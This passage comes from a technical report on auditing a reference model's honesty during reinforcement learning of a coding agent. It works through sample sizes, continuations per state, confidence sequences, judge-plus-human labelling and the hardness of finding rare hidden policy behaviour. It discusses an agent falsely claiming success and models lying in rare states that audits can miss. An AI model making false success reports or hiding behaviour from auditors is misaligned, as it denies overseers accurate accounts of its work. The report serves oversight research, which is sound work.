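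Filtering can distort the sample more. Because GRPO compares sessions on the same task, some training systems discard groups in which every session earned the same reward. If the coding agent claims success in all its sessions on a task, the filter removes the whole group, even if every claim was false. An auditor who wants to know which states the policy visits should therefore sample sessions before the filter. They should also take only one session per task, or account for similarity between sessions on the same task when calculating the margin of error.

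Rollouts can also lag behind the policy. To keep their hardware busy, some developers generate sessions with weights several updates old, and a long session may start under one version of the policy and finish under another. If the auditor records the version, they can apply the staleness limit from the previous section or correct a small lag by importance weighting. Choosing the first few hundred sessions to finish would favour short ones, so the auditor should choose sessions when they start.

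### How many states to sample

If the reference writes one report from each of n independent states, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(Q(1 − Q)/n), where Q is the score. In the earlier example with two kinds of state, the score was 18.4%. Estimating it to within 3 points requires

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.184\times0.816}{0.03^2}\approx 641.$$

That assumes a perfect judge. With the judge from the earlier example, which catches 90% of dishonest reports and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, the number rises to about 970, even if the auditor knows both rates exactly.

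Reports from the same state add less information than independent ones. In the earlier continuation test, with ten reports from each of 100 prefixes, the margin is 2.5 points if the reference lies 20% of the time at every prefix, but 7.8 points if all the lies come from 20 prefixes, because the second to tenth reports from a prefix then only repeat the first.

If the auditor takes m cuts from each session, and the results at any two of them have correlation ρ, the audit also needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many states. For four cuts and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 2.5, so the auditor needs about 1,600 states instead of 641, taken from 400 sessions.

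This design needs 241 fewer sessions than taking one cut in each of 641 sessions, but it adds about 960 states. At the invented prices, if the sessions are fresh, the auditor saves $482 on sessions and spends about $48 on the extra states. If the sessions are reused, using fewer of them saves no money, so one cut per session is cheaper.

### How many continuations per state

An auditor can also sample several continuations from each state. The best number depends on how much the reference's dishonesty rate, q, varies between states. Let σ_b² be the variance of q between states, and σ_w² the average variance within a state, which is the mean of q(1 − q). With n states and k continuations from each, the variance of the estimated score is (σ_b² + σ_w²/k)/n.

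If a state costs c_s and each continuation costs c_c to write and score, the total cost is n(c_s + kc_c). For a fixed budget, the auditor should therefore choose k to minimize

$$\Big(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\Big)(c_s+kc_c)=\sigma_b^2c_s+\sigma_w^2c_c+k\,\sigma_b^2c_c+\frac{\sigma_w^2c_s}{k}.$$

Only the last two terms depend on k. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$k^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_c}\times\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

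In the 18.4% example, the variance is 0.130 within states and 0.020 between them, a ratio of about 6.4. A fresh state costs $2.01 and each continuation costs $0.04, so the best number of continuations per fresh state is 18. A reused state costs only $0.01, which lowers the formula's result to 1.3. One continuation is better than two whenever the result is below √2, so the auditor should take one from each reused state.

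| | Fresh sessions, 1 report each | Fresh sessions, 18 reports each | Reused sessions, 1 report each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions needed for a 3-point margin | 641 | 117 | 641 |
| Reports to score | 641 | 2,106 | 641 |
| Policy rollouts | $1,282 | $234 | $0 |
| Restoring states | $6 | $1 | $6 |
| Reference continuations | $19 | $63 | $19 |
| Judge calls | $6 | $21 | $6 |
| 200 human labels | $400 | $400 | $400 |
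| Total | $1,714 | $719 | $432 |

*(Calculated from invented prices and rounded to the nearest dollar. Sample sizes assume a perfect judge and one cut per session.)*

Taking 18 reports from each fresh session cuts the total cost by more than half. Reusing sessions cuts it further, after which human labels make up over 90% of the cost.

The best number is sensitive to how much compute each step takes. The reference might need as much compute to read a very long prefix as it takes to write and score the continuation, in which case the formula gives 2.5, even for reused sessions. The example also treats all "tests failed" states as alike, but real states probably differ more, which would lower the best number.

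An auditor needs a pilot with at least two continuations per state to estimate the variance between states and the variance within them, because the auditor can't tell from a single report whether the reference always lies in that state or only sometimes. For the same reason, one continuation per state is a poor way to find individual states where the reference almost always lies (q near 1), though it is efficient for estimating the average.

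### Ruling out rare lies

When lies are very rare, the auditor may find none. If the reference lies at rate q, the chance of no lies in n independent reports is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on q of about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% or higher at 95% confidence therefore takes about 3,000 reports without a lie.

The requirement can be much stricter. In the earlier calculation with Δ/β = 3, the reference could lie in at most about 0.05% of reports if the optimal policy was to lie in no more than 1%. Confirming that takes about 6,000 reports with no lies. One lie among them would raise the number needed to about 9,500.

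Even a good reference can fail such a test. If it lies in 0.01% of reports, there is a 26% chance of at least one lie in 3,000 reports. The auditor should plan for a larger sample than the minimum and decide in advance what to do if a lie is found.

The reports have to come from independent states. Ten reports from each of 300 prefixes also make 3,000 reports, but if the reference always lies in a few states and never in the rest, they rule out only lying rates above 1%. Adding up the probabilities of particular lies doesn't help, because it gives only a lower bound on the rate.

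The judge's mistakes also matter more here. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it would flag about 150 of 3,000 honest reports, and people would have to read all 150. If it misses 10% of lies, the auditor needs about 3,330 reports instead of 3,000.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

These sample sizes apply to an auditor who chooses the number of reports in advance and looks at the result once. An auditor who wants to check after every report and stop early needs a confidence sequence, the method Balachandran used to audit updated models.

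Confidence sequences work like a series of bets. To test whether the reference lies in at least 1% of its reports, the auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on honesty at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. If the auditor expects a rate of about 0.1%, each honest report multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each lie multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If the true rate is 1% or more, the money does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most one in 20, so an auditor who reaches $20 can rule out rates of 1% and above with 95% confidence.

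This takes about 330 honest reports in a row, compared with 300 for the test with a fixed sample size. A lie adds about 250 to the number of honest reports needed but doesn't end the test. To get an interval, the auditor runs bets like this against every possible rate at once and keeps the rates that no bet has ruled out. The intervals after each report form the confidence sequence.

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, tested a new confidence sequence on 33,403 species labels from wildlife monitoring in Kenya. They wanted to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. When the method chose labels at random, it needed a median of 814 expert checks, compared with 4,021 for an older confidence sequence. When it favoured groups of labels whose errors were hard to predict, it needed 603.

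A conventional interval with a fixed sample size needed 1,481 checks on the same data. But on a set of image labels it needed 748, about half the new method's 1,394. The conventional figures are somewhat too low, because they rely on an approximation and on the true variance, which an auditor would not know. Still, a method that lets the auditor stop at any time can require more labels than one with a fixed sample size. An auditor who knows roughly what rate to expect, and will analyze the results only once, may do better with the simpler conventional formula.

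An auditor could apply the method to a saved set of reports by treating the judge's verdicts as the submitted labels and a person's verdicts as the expert labels. The guarantee would cover only those reports, so the auditor would need a random sample to draw conclusions about the policy's other states.

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of bet for a different question, whether a system performs below some threshold on any sufficiently common group of inputs. The auditor may choose each case after seeing the earlier results. In some experiments, about 20 cases were enough.

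A few audited states can suffice when the reference lies often. In the earlier example, it lies in 90% of the states that follow a failed database migration. If an auditor starts with $1 and bets on that rate against a ceiling of 20%, each lie multiplies the money by 4.5, so two lies in a row bring it to $20.25.

This search cannot estimate the average dishonesty rate, because the auditor looks for bad cases. Passing it is also weak evidence of honesty if the auditor searches badly. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a failing group. The migration states make up only 1% of the policy's reports, below the 5% minimum group size in those experiments.

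### Checking a judge with fewer human labels

Human labels are the largest remaining cost once the auditor reuses sessions. A cheap judge can score every report while people check a chosen subset, but the auditor has to combine the judge's scores and the human verdicts correctly. Ao and colleagues prove that if a judge's bias may differ between systems, no method can reliably choose the best system from the judge's scores alone. They also prove that if people check the cases that look suspicious and the auditor simply averages their verdicts, the answer can be wrong no matter how many cases they check.

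The solution is to give every report a known, non-zero chance of a human check and to weight the corrections accordingly:

$$\hat Q=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[F_i+\frac{A_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i-F_i)\Big].$$

Here F_i is 1 if the judge flags report i as dishonest, Y_i is 1 if a person would call it dishonest, A_i is 1 if a person checks it, and π_i is the probability that a person checks it.

In the earlier example, the judge flagged 220 of 1,000 reports. Of these, 180 were dishonest and 40 were false alarms, and the judge missed another 20 dishonest reports. Suppose people check every flagged report and a random tenth of the other 780. They remove the 40 false alarms and find, on average, two of the missed dishonest reports, each of which counts as ten because only a tenth were checked. The average estimate of the dishonesty rate is then (220 − 40 + 20)/1,000, or 20%, which is correct. This method takes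 298 human labels instead of 1,000.

Ao and colleagues show that the chance of checking a report should be proportional to the square root of the expected squared difference between the judge and the person. Here that means checking about 58% of flagged reports and 22% of the rest. Compared with a design that checks every flagged report, this uses the same number of labels but reduces the standard error due to choosing which reports to check from 1.3 to 1.0 points.

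In their simulations, this rule lowered the total cost of finding the best of four options by 48% to 50% compared with checking at a constant rate. On real data, the method chose the best of three customer-support systems in all 40 trials, but it identified the best of six models only 32% of the time on conversations from a standard chatbot benchmark. The top models were close, and the judge and the human annotators may have valued different qualities. A developer comparing candidate references on the policy's states would face the same difficulty if the references were similarly honest.

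*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines selective checking with a confidence sequence. The method learns to predict the human label from several judges' scores and sends people the cases where that label is most uncertain. In one test, which estimated how often a language model agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the strongest alternative. Across the paper's experiments, it reduced the number of human labels needed by roughly 10% to 25%.

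Gao and colleagues also used simulated data to test simpler rules for choosing which cases to check. Checking the cases where the judges were unsure worked about as well as checking at random, and checking the cases where the judges disagreed worked much worse. An auditor therefore can't assume that disagreement between judges shows where human labels are most useful.

Their guarantee assumes that cases are independent, that they come from a population that does not change, and that human labels have no errors. Reports from a single checkpoint could meet the first two conditions if each session supplied only one state, but reports pooled over a training run would not.

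None of these 2026 papers tests its method on a reference model's honesty, so their savings are only a guide to what an audit might achieve. A method that saved 20% of human labels would cut the $432 budget by $80, or almost a fifth, but the $1,714 budget by less than 5%, because most of the larger budget pays for policy sessions.

### A lower bound on finding hidden behaviour

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) prove that some audits must take a great deal of work. In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, an auditor must identify which of M policies a developer has deployed, when all of them earn nearly the maximum reward. The auditor may choose any state and learn the exact probability of each action the deployed policy might take there.

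The theorem's two main conditions are that the M policies differ enough in how often they visit states and take actions there, and that at most b of them depart from a shared default behaviour in any one state. After n queries, the chance of identifying the right policy is at most (nb + 1)/M, so the auditor needs on the order of M/b queries. With 1,024 policies and b = 1, a 90% chance of success requires at least 921 queries.

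The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of policies, M, so it is exponential in log₂M, the number of bits needed to name one policy, which is 10 in this case. Shihab and colleagues use "capacity" for a closely related measure of the variety among near-optimal policies.

High capacity alone does not make an audit hard. An 8-by-8 grid has 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners, but an auditor can identify the policy's route in 14 queries by asking for its action at the start and then at each square it reaches. Many routes share each move, so each answer rules out many of them at once.

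The theorem does not cover an auditor who samples the policy's own trajectories. In the example that proves the bound is achievable, the environment sends the policy at random into one of M branches, and the policy behaves unusually in only one. Sampling trajectories would not make that branch easier to find. With 1,024 branches, the auditor would need about 2,360 trajectories for a 90% chance of seeing it.

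Auditing the occupancy-weighted average is much easier, because that branch accounts for only one session in 1,024. Even if the reference always lied there, the score would change by at most 0.1 points, and 641 states would still be enough for a margin of 3 points. The audit becomes hard again if the auditor wants to rule out lies in every rare state where a lie would do great harm.

Shihab and colleagues suggest reducing the number of candidate policies by penalizing any departure from the occupancy of a trusted reference. On a 6-by-6 grid, a penalty weight of 0.03 cut the 252 shortest routes to four, and a weight of 0.10 left only the reference's own. Their proof requires a reference that already earns the maximum reward, which is rarely true of a model that developers are about to train further. They also acknowledge that the reference must be trustworthy, so an honesty audit that uses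 their method depends on the reference's honesty, which is the property it is meant to measure.
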